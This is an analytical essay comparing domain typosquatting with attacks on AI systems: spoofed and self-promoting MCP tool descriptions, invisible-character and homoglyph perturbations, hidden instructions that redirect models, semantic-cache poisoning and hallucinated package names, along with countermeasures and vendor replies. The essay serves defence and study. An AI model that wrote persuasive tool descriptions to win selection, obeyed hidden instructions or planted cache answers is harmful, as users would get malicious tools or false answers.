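Taxonomies of MCP threats draw the lines differently. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists name spoofing, in which tools with similar names draw calls away from genuine ones, as a separate threat from manipulating a model's preferences. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) also lists the squatting of package names separately from attempts to influence selection. It makes registries responsible for stopping the squatting, and the software that connects agents to servers responsible for handling the influence. On this division, name spoofing is the natural counterpart of typosquatting, and persuasion is a different problem.

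The distinction is useful for assigning responsibility, but it is hard to maintain when a model chooses the tool. Shen and colleagues' category of name spoofing includes homographs, which are also used in domain-name attacks, but it also includes descriptions full of search terms and phrases that claim priority. They list almost the same methods under preference manipulation. A model reads the name and description together, so an attacker has good reason to change both.

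The field cases fit the taxonomies better than they fit the search precedent. The false Postmark server, the official-looking ClawHub scopes and the copied Paperclip skills all imitated someone else's identity, and none is known to have succeeded because a model preferred its description. Popularity played a part in the Paperclip case, since the skills spent much of July on a trending list, but they still used a copied name.

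One reason may be that people usually decide which servers to install. Suppose 100,000 people use an email server and one in 1,000 also installs a lookalike. If the agents of people with both servers choose between them at random, the lookalike gets as much mail as 50 users send. A description that leads agents to choose the lookalike 94 percent of the time raises this to 94 users, while persuading twice as many people to install it would raise it to 100, even if agents still chose at random.

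A tool's description matters more when an agent searches an open registry for itself. If the agent chose at random among 20 equivalent tools, each would get 5 percent of the tasks, so a description that always won would multiply the attacker's share by 20. In Wang's exploratory test with five tools, where random choice would give each 20 percent, three models chose the promotional one every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 47 percent of trials. As more agents find their own tools, attackers will have more to gain from descriptions and less need to copy a famous name. They will then probably target common tasks, such as sending email, rather than well-known products.

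Investigators could also be missing attacks of this kind. Li and Gao searched the descriptions on four registries and found only 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, most of them demonstrations. But they looked for commands and attention-grabbing labels, so they would have missed ordinary praise. Investigators can compare a copied name with the original, but a malicious tool that calls itself the best looks the same as an honest one that does so. Other information that might help to tell them apart is often missing. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examined 1.43 million skills and found that more than 99 percent had a name and a description, but only 20 percent gave a version number and 11 percent a licence.

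## Does the comparison hold for slightly altered prompts?

The comparison with typosquatting holds when a service treats two different questions as the same and gives one user an answer it produced for another. An attacker can exploit this by getting a false answer stored first. The comparison does not hold when a user's typing error makes a model's answer worse, or when someone alters text on purpose so that a model or filter misreads it. People often confuse these three problems, but neither of the last two lets an outsider wait for other people's mistakes, as a typosquatter does.

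### How text becomes tokens

A language model receives numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Developers usually build the list by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token and rarer words as several. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) describes a small Microsoft model whose tokeniser may cut "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness".

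Small changes can therefore alter the input a lot. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example from the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 2, in which only the capital letters change.

| Text | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| This is a string, or is it? | 1596, 603, 476, 2067, 235269, 689, 603, 665, 235336 |
| this Is a sTRIng, or is It? | 235251, 11446, 2125, 476, 485, 3475, 8642, 235269, 689, 496, 235277, 1165, 235336 |

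A person reads both versions as the same sentence, but the model receives nine tokens for the first and thirteen for the second. Only four tokens appear in both, those for "a", the comma, "or" and the question mark. The word "string" is one token in the first version and three in the second.

Replacing a character with a lookalike can have the same effect without any visible change. In Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, the Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is 1072. The tokeniser works from those numbers, so it usually splits a word differently when the word contains the Cyrillic letter.

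Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) report in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that random character changes disturb the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping whole words at the same rate. Part of that ratio comes from how they define the rate. Changing 10 percent of characters damages about 41 percent of five-letter words, while dropping 10 percent of words leaves the other 90 percent intact.

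Different tokens don't always produce a different answer. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models maths problems from the GSM8K test with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B, a fairly large open model, fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent correct, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8 to 69.6 percent. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) also found that models did worse, on average, as the tokens became smaller. Large models can evidently recover most words from unfamiliar tokens as long as the letters are right.

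### A user's typo

Typing errors change the letters as well as the tokens. Belinkov and Bisk showed in 2018 that misspellings made machine translation much worse, and Gan and colleagues found in 2024 that a few typos could sharply reduce language models' performance on reasoning tasks.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed 10 percent of the words in each question. They either replaced one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. The table shows average accuracy on four tests, which covered reading, everyday physical knowledge, choosing the next sentence and maths.

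| Model | No typos | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Extended reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos, which is surprising because the extra steps could help it identify the intended words. But the OpenAI models were tested on only 100 questions from each test set, so chance may explain part of the difference.

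The largest losses came in maths, where Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5 percent to 70.6 percent with neighbouring keys and to 56.9 percent with swapped letters. Some of this loss occurs because the typo changes the question, not because the model misreads it. If a typo turns 12 apples into 21, a model that correctly answers the question as typed gets no credit. Zhu and colleagues looked at problems that the four open models had solved before letters or digits were swapped. The answer became wrong 77 percent of the time when a typo affected a number, and 33 percent of the time otherwise.

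The results also vary between the paper's own experiments. Swapping letters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 28 percentage points on the maths problems in the main test, but by only about one point in a later test of 500 problems with the same typo rate. The later test was designed to preserve the meaning of each question. If the typos left the numbers unchanged, that could explain much of the difference.

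In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated keyboard typos in 12 languages, but left numbers unchanged, and tested 18 open models. On a reading test, the Qwen models' average score fell from over 50 to about 45 when the number of typos equalled 10 percent of the number of words. In maths, it fell from about 40 to 27, but only at a typo rate of 70 percent. The models and languages differ from those in the other study, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that damaged numbers cause much of the harm at low typo rates.

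Natural errors also do less damage than random ones. Zhao and colleagues found that their realistic typos, which people in most languages judged more natural, did less damage than changes that ignored the keyboard. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that hitting a neighbouring key reduced accuracy less than typing an arbitrary wrong letter, and that keyboard errors reduced it less than voice-transcription errors. Models have probably seen many common typos in their training text. Larger models also cope better with typos, although *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that even the larger models it tested lost some accuracy.

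Correcting the text before the model answers can help, but it can also lower accuracy. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a spell-checker recovered 30 percent of the lost accuracy on reading questions with neighbouring-key errors, but made results worse when letters were swapped. A spell-checker also can't tell that 12 has been mistyped as 21, because both are valid numbers. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the reading questions before answering them, its accuracy fell from 73 to 13 percent because it also changed the passages that held the answers.

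### Text altered on purpose

Deliberate changes can alter a text much more than typing mistakes do, because the person making them can choose ones that readers won't notice. Research on such changes predates current chatbots. In 2018, a method called HotFlip searched for small character changes that would make a text classifier choose the wrong label. A year later, Pruthi and colleagues proposed a defence that recognised misspelled words before classifying the text.

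The clearest recent measurements come from attempts to stop students cheating. Zhuo and colleagues added invisible characters after every visible one in an exam question. The student sees the normal question, but pasting it into a chatbot also pastes the invisible characters. With one invisible character per visible one, "the" becomes six tokens. The table shows accuracy on the same maths problems as before.

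| Hidden characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

The same text can therefore be nearly unreadable for one model and only slightly harder to read for another. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the hidden characters raised its accuracy from 57.5 to 72.8 percent with one hidden character, but hardly helped with three. A student could also clean the text with a simple program before pasting it.

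*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) tries a visible version, in which teachers replace characters such as the digit 7 with lookalikes. Popular chatbots recognise many of these swaps and restore the original character. The researchers therefore ask the chatbots about each lookalike and use only the ones the chatbots fail to identify, so the list may need updating with every new model.

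The same weakness affects automated moderation: *Data interference* (2025) notes that lookalike characters can disrupt tools for detecting hate speech.

One defence used for domain names, character normalisation, does carry over to prompts. It converts different versions of a character into one standard form before software compares or reads the text. Without it, software would treat two versions of the same character as unrelated, whether they appear in a name or a prompt. Unicode's standard forms cover only part of the problem. They turn the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text into ordinary ones, but they keep the Latin and Cyrillic "a" apart because these are different letters. Catching that swap takes a separate table of lookalikes, and applying the table to everything would corrupt genuine Russian text. Normalisation also doesn't catch ordinary typos, because they consist of normal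 letters.

### One answer for two questions

A semantic cache saves a service money by reusing answers to similar questions. It uses embeddings to compare the meaning of each new question with the meanings of earlier ones. If the closest earlier question is similar enough, the service returns its stored answer without running the model. Otherwise, the model answers and the cache stores the new question with its answer.

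In symbols, the cache reuses the answer to a stored question k for a new question n if

similarity(k, n) ≥ t

where t is a threshold that the operator chooses. The usual similarity score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.

"How many days are there in February 2027?" and "How many days are there in February 2028?" differ by one character and are about the same subject, but the answers are 28 and 29. A similarity threshold low enough to accept honest rewordings of the first question may also accept the second.

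Such errors are common even without an attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed 63,796 chatbot prompts through a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90. By the benchmark's labels, 84.2 percent of the matches paired questions that needed different answers. Some of the cached answers may still have been acceptable, since the labels only show which questions the benchmark groups together.

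Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those that the model answered afresh. With a fixed threshold of 0.97, the worst result was about 5 percent, ten times the strictest limit they set. They also built a cache that adjusts how freely it reuses answers in response to its errors. It stayed within the limit in all 15 of their main tests, but it reused fewer answers. At a limit of 1 percent, it reused answers for 6.9 percent of web searches, compared with 23.2 percent for the fixed threshold.

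An attacker can create these false matches on purpose. The attacker sends a request that resembles a popular question but also contains text that steers the answer. The cache stores the model's response, and people who later ask the popular question receive it. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both tested this attack.

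| Cache | Success rate, Wu and colleagues | Match rate, Zhang, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache (open source) | 88% | 86.9% |
| Amazon's AWS | 82% | 80.6% |
| Microsoft's Azure | 89% | 88.3% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 87% | Not tested |

The columns measure slightly different things. The first is how often the attack delivered the intended answer, and the second is how often an ordinary question matched the planted entry. In both cases the attackers had only an ordinary customer's access to the cloud services and could not see how they worked inside. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found that a request tuned to one embedding model matched on a different one in 50 to 87 percent of cases. When they attacked a cache of an agent's tool calls, the agent chose the right tool on 8.7 percent of tasks, down from 93.2 percent.

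They argue that the weakness is inherent in the design. A conventional hash function turns data into a short code that changes completely when one character changes, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same code. A semantic cache, by contrast, is useful only if similar questions match.

That argument applies to caches that compare only embeddings. Zhang, Yao and colleagues built a filter that also uses the stored text. It deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the remainder is closer to the new question than the full stored question was. If so, and the deleted part seems to have shaped the answer, the filter rejects the match. It blocked 82 to 98 percent of planted entries while rejecting about 5 percent of valid matches.

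False alarms cause much less trouble in a cache than in a package registry, where somebody has to review each one. When a cache rejects a valid match, the service just runs the model again.

### Which of these is squatting?

Squatting needs cheap, first-come registration, a namespace that many people share, and errors that recur.

| | User's typo | Text altered on purpose | Shared semantic cache |
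|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can occupy in advance | Nothing | Nothing | The stored answer to a question |
| Whose requests go wrong | The user's own | The sender's own | Other people's |
| Who gains | Nobody | The sender | The attacker |

Typing errors recur in prompts too, but a misspelled prompt still goes to the model the user chose, so a squatter gets no traffic from it. Someone who alters text on purpose benefits directly when the model misreads it, without needing anyone else to make a mistake. Neither case involves a scarce name, a registration fee or an owner who might object, so the squatter's profit formula, N × p × q × v − c, does not apply.

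A shared cache fits the formula much better. N is the number of times people ask the question, and p is the share of those requests that match the planted entry. Suppose people ask a question 1,000 times a day and an attacker keeps a false answer in place all day. If 80 percent of the requests match, 800 people get the false answer. For a misspelled domain that catches one visitor in 10,000 to reach as many people, the real site would need 8 million visits a day.

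The motives overlap too. Wu and colleagues list misinformation, links to malicious sites, and targeted advertising, such as promoting a little-known brand to people who ask for the best product of its kind.

The main economic difference is that a domain registration lasts a year, while a cache entry may last only seconds. GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries by default and drops the oldest when it needs space. Alibaba's cache deletes each entry after 10 seconds by default, so an attacker would have to plant the answer 8,640 times a day. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per request, that would cost $8.64 a day, or about one cent for each of the 800 people. The squatter in the earlier example paid about the same per visit, $10 for 1,000 visits, but registered the name only once.

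Popularity can also work against the attacker. When an entry expires, the next person to ask the question replaces it with a genuine answer. If ten people a second ask the question and the attacker asks once a second, the attacker will be first only about one time in eleven, unless the timing is very precise. With such short expiry times, moderately popular questions may be better targets than the most popular ones, where the domain record would predict attacks.

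Unlike someone who mistypes a domain name, the victim of a planted answer may also have asked the right question. Wu and colleagues compare their attack to DNS cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false record in the domain name system so that even a correctly typed name leads to the wrong machine. Cache poisoning is a closer precedent for how the attack catches its victims, but typosquatting is still a useful one for how the attacker claims a place before they arrive.

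The attack also depends on users sharing a cache. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that giving each user a separate cache would stop attackers from reaching other people, but the service would then reuse fewer answers and pay for more model runs. Both papers report experiments rather than attacks on the public, and neither measures how many services share a cache between strangers.

### The gap between people and machines

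A critic could reply that this analysis gives too much weight to who profits. Typo domains and near-miss prompts both exploit a gap between what a person perceives and what a machine matches, so perhaps they belong together regardless of the economics. The best support for this argument is *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which tested five leading models on instructions written in characters that people can't see. It warns that such text could redirect a model without any visible sign. Someone who checks the document sees nothing wrong, just as the reader of a homograph link sees a familiar name.

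The reply is right about lookalike and invisible characters, which is why normalisation helps with both names and prompts. It works less well for the other cases, where the mismatch between person and machine can run the other way. A homograph looks to a person like the name it imitates, but the machine stores the two as different strings, and normalisation fixes this by merging them. A person can tell the February questions apart, but the cache may treat them as the same question. Since the cache already merges too much, it needs a way to keep similar questions separate.

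The gap is also no basis for predicting how attackers will behave. It exists whenever a user mistypes a question, but nobody has a reason to collect those errors. Hidden instructions are a real threat, but an attacker has to get the model to read a document that contains them, such as an email or a web page. How often that happens depends on how much material from strangers the model reads and what it can do afterwards, not on the price of a domain name or the rate of typing errors.

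## Which countermeasures worked for domains, and which carry over to AI?

Trademark owners win nearly all the domain disputes they bring, but they bring too few to reduce typosquatting much. Measures that apply to every name, such as prices and registry rules, look more promising. Package registries already have such rules and can remove a malicious package far faster than a company can recover a domain. Agents that look up repositories and skills have less protection, partly because most of the companies involved say the problem lies outside their security programmes.

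### One name at a time

Before 1999, a company that wanted to recover a misspelling of its name usually had to sue. Moore and Edelman put the cost at tens of thousands of dollars in lawyers' time per dispute, while the squatter paid tens of dollars to register the name. Two reforms in 1999 were meant to correct this imbalance.

ICANN introduced the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), an arbitration procedure that everyone who registers a .com name must accept. The trademark owner files a complaint and pays a fee, which was $1,300 to $4,000 when Moore and Edelman wrote. The owner must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, and that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name and registered and used it in bad faith. If the arbitrator agrees, the registrar cancels the name or transfers it to the owner, but the squatter pays no damages.

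The US Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act (ACPA) lets courts award damages of $1,000 to $100,000 per name. It also lets a trademark owner sue the domain name itself, in a court near the registrar or registry, which helps when the squatter registered under a false identity.

In theory, these damages are large enough to deter anyone. The squatter in the earlier example made $40 a year from each name, so a one in 25 chance each year of paying a $1,000 penalty would wipe out the profit. In 2008 Verizon won $33 million from the registrar OnlineNIC for more than 600 misspellings, or about $50,000 each. With a penalty that large, a one in 1,250 chance would be enough. But OnlineNIC had ignored the lawsuit, and months later Moore and Edelman still found at least 767 misspellings of two Verizon addresses.

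Trademark owners used arbitration much more often. They filed over 45,000 complaints between 1999 and August 2009 and recovered the names in more than 85 percent of disputes. Even if every complaint had concerned a misspelling, the total would equal less than 5 percent of the 938,000 typo domains that Moore and Edelman estimated were in use.

The numbers have grown since, but not enough to change this picture. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles the most disputes, received 6,192 cases in 2023, 6,168 in 2024 and a record 6,282 in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). However, GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that the total number of decisions from all five arbitration providers fell very slightly that year.

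GigaLaw's *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* reports that arbitrators ruled on 3,015 names that quarter and transferred 94 percent of them to the complainant. Complainants probably choose their clearest cases, which would help explain the high success rate. At that pace, arbitrators would rule on about 12,000 names a year, while the 2024 census by Wung and colleagues found about 550,000 parked lookalikes of 721 websites.

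The procedure may still deter some squatters. Agten and colleagues compared 13 domain endings in 2013 and found that squatters had taken the largest share of possible misspellings under the two endings where only a court could settle a dispute. Two endings are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences between the countries.

Package takedowns are much faster than domain disputes. PyPI blocked the best-documented AI lookalikes within half an hour, and nobody had to own a trademark, pay a fee or wait for a hearing. If a package's code steals passwords, the registry can act on that alone, without deciding who has the better right to the name, as a domain arbitrator must.

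A registry can also prevent anyone from registering the name afterwards. npm did this with 13 of the names that Churilov's models suggested. If it had released them, another attacker could have reused them.

Takedowns work less well when there is no malicious code to find. A registry has little reason to remove an empty package that an attacker is saving for later. Takedowns can also be slow when an attack begins with written instructions, as with the copied Paperclip skills.

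### Buying the misspellings first

A company can register likely misspellings itself and forward visitors to the right site. The 500 popular sites that Agten and colleagues studied had about 56 simple misspellings each. Buying all 56 would cost roughly $620 a year at the current wholesale price of a .com name. Yet 344 of the sites had no defensive registrations, and the Huffington Post had the most, with 57.

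Registering only some of the misspellings of a domain may achieve little. Bank of America had defensive registrations, but squatters held 46 other misspellings of its address. Two Indian banks in the sample had no defensive registrations, and squatters held 42 misspellings of one bank's address and 43 of the other's. Owners also have to keep paying for the names they register. During the seven months of the study, about three names a week passed from squatters to legitimate owners and about two a week passed from legitimate owners to squatters, some of them because a company had let its registration lapse.

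In 2009, Corporation Service Company, which manages domain names for businesses, announced that brand owners could have avoided $220 million in recovery costs by spending $1 million on registrations. Moore and Edelman cite this announcement for their dispute figures. But $1 million is about $22 for each of the 45,000 disputes, so the calculation apparently covers only the names that ended in a dispute, which nobody could have identified in advance.

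A company can't register every lookalike of its domain because a squatter can always add another word. Wung and colleagues found about 3,200 lookalikes per site, including ones with added words and changed endings. Registering that many would cost a company around $35,000 a year.

Reserving even a small fraction of the names that language models invent could help, although 16 models produced more than 205,000 of them in the 2024 tests. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models produced account for 42 percent of those models' errors, and most of the others came up too rarely to be of much use to an attacker.

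A registry can reserve a name at no cost by adding it to a list. Only 53 names on Churilov's earlier list were still open to outsiders and would have needed reserving. His survey of five models cost $1,160, which is less than the cost of registering all the simple misspellings of two popular websites' domain names for a year.

The registries would have to do this themselves, because PyPI's policy treats an empty package that only holds a name as invalid. They would also have to repeat the survey whenever an important model came out, because models mostly invent different names. For any two of Churilov's models, only about 22 percent of the names that either invented were invented by both. The overlap was 18 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same company. The shared names may last longer than the others, since they seem to come from patterns common to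 many models, but nobody has yet tracked them across model generations.

Defensive registration takes the fewest registrations when most wrong guesses for a skill or repository use the same few names. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, nearly all requests for ClawHub's second most popular skill used a single wrong name, which ClawHub could have pointed to the real skill. The owner of a new GitHub project could open a free account under the project's name, since models often guess that the owner and the project share a name. This wouldn't help with wrong guesses that name someone else's account, but an attacker can't easily use those either.

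### Making squatting unprofitable

A higher price makes more names unprofitable, and squatters did take smaller shares of the misspellings under Brazil's and Japan's expensive domain endings.

A fee for publishing packages would do little to deter an attacker who expects to steal a key worth $500, but it would matter more to someone who registers invented names in bulk. In the earlier example, an attacker who registered all 2,282 names on Churilov's list could expect to earn about $1,400 before PyPI or npm blocked them, so a fee of $1 per name would turn that into a loss. However, honest developers, many of whom give their work away, would pay most of the fees, and npm alone has about 4.2 million package names.

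The alternative is to reduce the squatter's income. Moore and Edelman called advertising platforms the least-cost avoiders largely because of what Google could already do. Its search engine corrected users' spelling, so the company had the technology to recognise a misspelled domain. Google also received the domain's name whenever it chose advertisements for the page. It could therefore compare the name with a list of popular sites and refuse to show advertisements if it was a misspelling of one.

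Moore and Edelman also suggested that platforms could choose their partners more carefully, drop those that squatted, deduct penalties from their payments, or require a deposit that a squatter would forfeit. They expected this to work better than suing large squatters, because their domains would tend to scatter among many smaller squatters, who would still need somebody to pay them for advertisements.

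Google took the opposite view. On its complaints page, it told trademark owners to settle disputes with the names' registrants, because Google did not choose the names and was "not in a position to arbitrate trademark disputes". This is partly reasonable, since many names that resemble a famous one belong to unrelated businesses. But Moore and Edelman were asking Google to withhold advertisements, not to take names away. If Google did this to an honest site by mistake, the owner would lose some income but keep the domain.

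Google restricted advertising revenue from parked domains about 15 years later, in a different way. Until early 2025, its customers' ads could appear on parked domains by default. Krebs on Security (2025), citing the security company Infoblox, reports that Google then changed the default. Advertisers now have to opt in, according to Fox News' *Most parked domains now push scams malware*. The change affects all parked domains, including those that aren't misspellings.

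By the end of 2025, parked domains were sending many visitors straight to sites that had bought the traffic, instead of showing them a page of links. In large-scale experiments by Infoblox, more than 90 percent of visits led to scams, malware or other harmful content, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Krebs on Security explains that affiliate networks often resold this traffic several times, until the final buyer had no business relationship with the parking company. Infoblox did not accuse the parking or advertising platforms of taking part in the malicious advertising.

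This appears to contradict the 2024 census, which classed 24 percent of lookalikes as parked and only about 0.25 percent as malicious. However, the census classified domains, while Infoblox followed visits. Fox News also reports that parked domains often show a harmless page to people using a VPN, a service that hides their location, but redirect people at home. A research crawler running in a data centre could easily have seen the harmless version, so earlier counts may have missed a lot of malicious behaviour.

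Infoblox thinks Google's change may have unintentionally increased the danger. The formula shows how. Suppose a name costs $10 a year and earns $50 from advertisements. If the advertising income disappears but a seller of fake security software will pay $20 for the same visitors, the squatter still makes $10 and keeps the name. Squatters would drop only names whose next-best use earned less than $10, so there would be fewer squatted names, but the remaining ones would do more harm.

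The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Some misspelled domains were already alternating between scams and advertisements in 2013. Infoblox also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells protection against dangerous domains. A better test would compare the number of typo domains and their contents before and after Google's change.

Publishers of malicious packages start with theft, so intermediaries have no milder source of income to cut off. For packages and agent tools, intermediaries therefore have to reduce the number of people a lookalike reaches.

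### Whose job is it to stop a hallucinated address?

In 2026 Spira and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack, in which an agent fetches a malicious repository or skill because the model gets the name of the intended one wrong. Most replies resembled Google's old answer to trademark owners.

| Company or project | Reply | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Not a security risk | Anyone may create a repository under a free name; the fault lies with models and agents |
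| Cline | Will consider changes | May add warnings or other safeguards |
| Cursor | Not eligible for a reward | The programme excludes requests to run untrusted instructions, including cloning an untrusted repository |
| Google | Filed a bug | The product team will decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | Out of scope | The programme excludes model responses without a further, verifiable security impact |
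| OpenClaw | Out of scope | Users are responsible for the skills they install |
| Anthropic | Out of scope | The programme excludes hallucinations, and other companies make the applications |
| xAI | Out of scope | Model problems go to a separate safety team |
| ClawHub | Accepts that there is a risk | Is considering reserved names, checks for similar names and a search before installation |
| NanoClaw | Not a vulnerability | The agent runs in an isolated environment |

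Seven of the ten said the problem was outside the scope of their programmes or denied that it was a vulnerability. GitHub attributed the problem to the agents, Anthropic to the makers of the applications, and OpenClaw to the user.

The companies have a reasonable case. Most of these replies came from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding specific faults the company can repair. A model's tendency to guess wrong isn't that kind of fault, and a company that paid for every wrong answer would soon be overwhelmed with claims. GitHub's case is particularly strong because nobody broke into an account or bypassed a control. GitHub receives a valid request for a repository that exists and can't tell that the user meant another one.

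A company that turns down a claim may also still act. Cursor replied on 23 March, and its April version searched for repositories much more often than its January version did. It is unknown whether the report had anything to do with the change.

Still, the least-cost avoider is whoever can prevent the harm most easily, regardless of who is at fault. For repositories, that is probably the company that makes the coding assistant, because its software receives the user's request and can look up the repository's owner before running the command. For skills, the registry is better placed because it has both names of every skill, and its own installation guide seems to cause many of the mistakes.

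ClawHub replied that registering a wrong name isn't enough for an attack because the registry scans skills and blocks malicious ones. Spira and colleagues counter that other researchers have bypassed such scans with fairly simple techniques. They also cite a study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. NanoClaw's isolation limits the damage to the rest of the computer, but an attacker could still take anything the user had given the agent access to.

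Spira and colleagues also suggest that platforms like GitHub could forbid two owners from using the same project name. This would stop the attack they tested, but it would also interfere with the routine practice of copying a project under its original name to work on it. It would also give attackers a new reason to squat, since they could register a promising name first and keep the real project from using it.

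### Rules about names

The domain system accepts almost any unregistered name, but package registries can refuse some. PyPI ignores differences in capital letters, hyphens, dots and underscores when it compares names, and it keeps a list of prohibited names. Since 2017, npm has rejected any new name that matches an existing one after punctuation is removed. These rules block such names at registration, before anyone can install the wrong package by mistake.

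A simple rule about punctuation can stop many attacks, since the largest campaign in *Beyond Typosquatting* relied on changes to punctuation. PyPI's normalisation and prohibited list together left only 41 of the 121 PyPI names on Churilov's earlier list open to registration.

The rules don't catch names that are merely similar to an existing one. PyPI accepted deepseeek, which has an extra letter, and mlflow-ui, which has an extra word. Rejecting every name one letter away from an existing package would also turn away many honest developers, and protecting only the most popular packages would leave the rest open to imitation.

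Namespaces remove the need to judge whether two names are too similar. On npm, only the owner of a scope such as @ember can publish under it. Sixteen invented npm names came up in all five of Churilov's models. Four of them are in the @ember scope, and those four account for 148 of the 209 times the models produced any of the 16. Outsiders can't exploit those errors, although the models still make them.

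A namespace protects users only if the registry checks who owns it, which ClawHub had failed to do for some official-looking scopes. Attackers can also copy a package's name without the publisher's part, as one campaign did with about 200 npm packages. A namespace also doesn't protect an agent that invents the owner of a GitHub repository, because the error is in the namespace itself.

Even a verified publisher can lose control of a name. npm's Trusted Publishing feature lets a project's automated build system on GitHub release new versions without a stored password. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) describes research by the security company Bloom Security, which found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. Someone who obtained a name that its original owner had given up could therefore inherit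 the right to publish. More than 1,500 packages were exposed until GitHub fixed the problem on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

### Signed tools

Anyone can copy the name and description of an agent's tool, but a digital signature is much harder to forge. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures to the Model Context Protocol. A tool's provider would use a secret key to sign the tool's definition, which includes its name, description, version, inputs and permissions. The program that connects the agent to the tool would check the signature with the provider's public key, and could hide tools that failed the check or warn the user about them.

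Signatures also make changes visible, so if a provider altered the definition, the program would ask the user to approve the tool again. The definition can include a fingerprint of the tool's technical interface, so a change there would also require a new version. A further extension would add a separate service to check each call against rules, such as one that bars a calendar tool from reading private documents.

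The proposal would block an impostor who claims to be a known provider, as well as some tools that turn malicious after approval. The false Postmark server shows two gaps. Its author could have signed it with their own key, and a user who had never received Postmark's key would have had nothing to compare it with. The server also later began copying emails to the attacker, which required a change to its hidden code but not necessarily to its definition or interface. If those stayed the same, the signature would have remained valid.

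Bhatt and colleagues published example code but no measurements of how many attacks the system stops or how often users approve a dangerous change. They acknowledge that providers would have to protect their keys, that the checks would slow tools down, and that the scheme would need wide adoption. An agent also can't tell from a signature whether a flattering description is true, so the scheme offers little protection against an unknown provider who uses their real identity and claims their tool is the best.

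A company can avoid some of these problems by running its own registry, where an administrator approves each tool before agents can find it. An attacker then can't reach the company's agents just by registering a convincing name. The administrator may still approve the wrong tool, but one careful check protects everyone in the company.

### Controls on the developer's machine

Developers can protect themselves without waiting for a registry to act. A lockfile records the exact version of each package in a project, usually with a fingerprint of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same files. An allowlist permits only approved packages. A waiting period makes the installer skip anything published too recently. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has offered this setting since 2025.

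The table applies these controls to four kinds of attack. The answers follow from how the controls work rather than from experiments. They assume that the allowlist permits any version of an approved package.

| Attack | Lockfile | Allowlist | One-day waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lookalike, removed within an hour | Doesn't help | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| New lookalike that nobody notices for months | Doesn't help | Blocks it unless someone approves it | Only delays it |
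| Malicious release of a genuine package, removed within an hour | Blocks it until the project updates | Doesn't help | Blocks it |
| Malicious release of a genuine package that nobody notices for weeks | Blocks it until the project updates | Doesn't help | Only delays it |

A lockfile mainly protects against takeovers, because a project that keeps installing the old version of a package won't receive a malicious new one. It doesn't stop a developer from adding the wrong package in the first place, and every colleague who installs from the lockfile will then get the wrong package too.

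A one-day waiting period would have protected anyone who used it from both DeepSeek lookalikes and mlflow-ui. The wait only helps if someone finds the malware in the meantime, but the finder can be a security company with a scanner instead of a victim, as happened with the DeepSeek packages.

Attackers can wait too, and some on npm have already added malware days after publishing a harmless package. The installer should therefore check the age of each version as well as the package, so that every new version starts a new waiting period. Even that would have failed against the Paperclip skills, which remained malicious for three weeks. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them.

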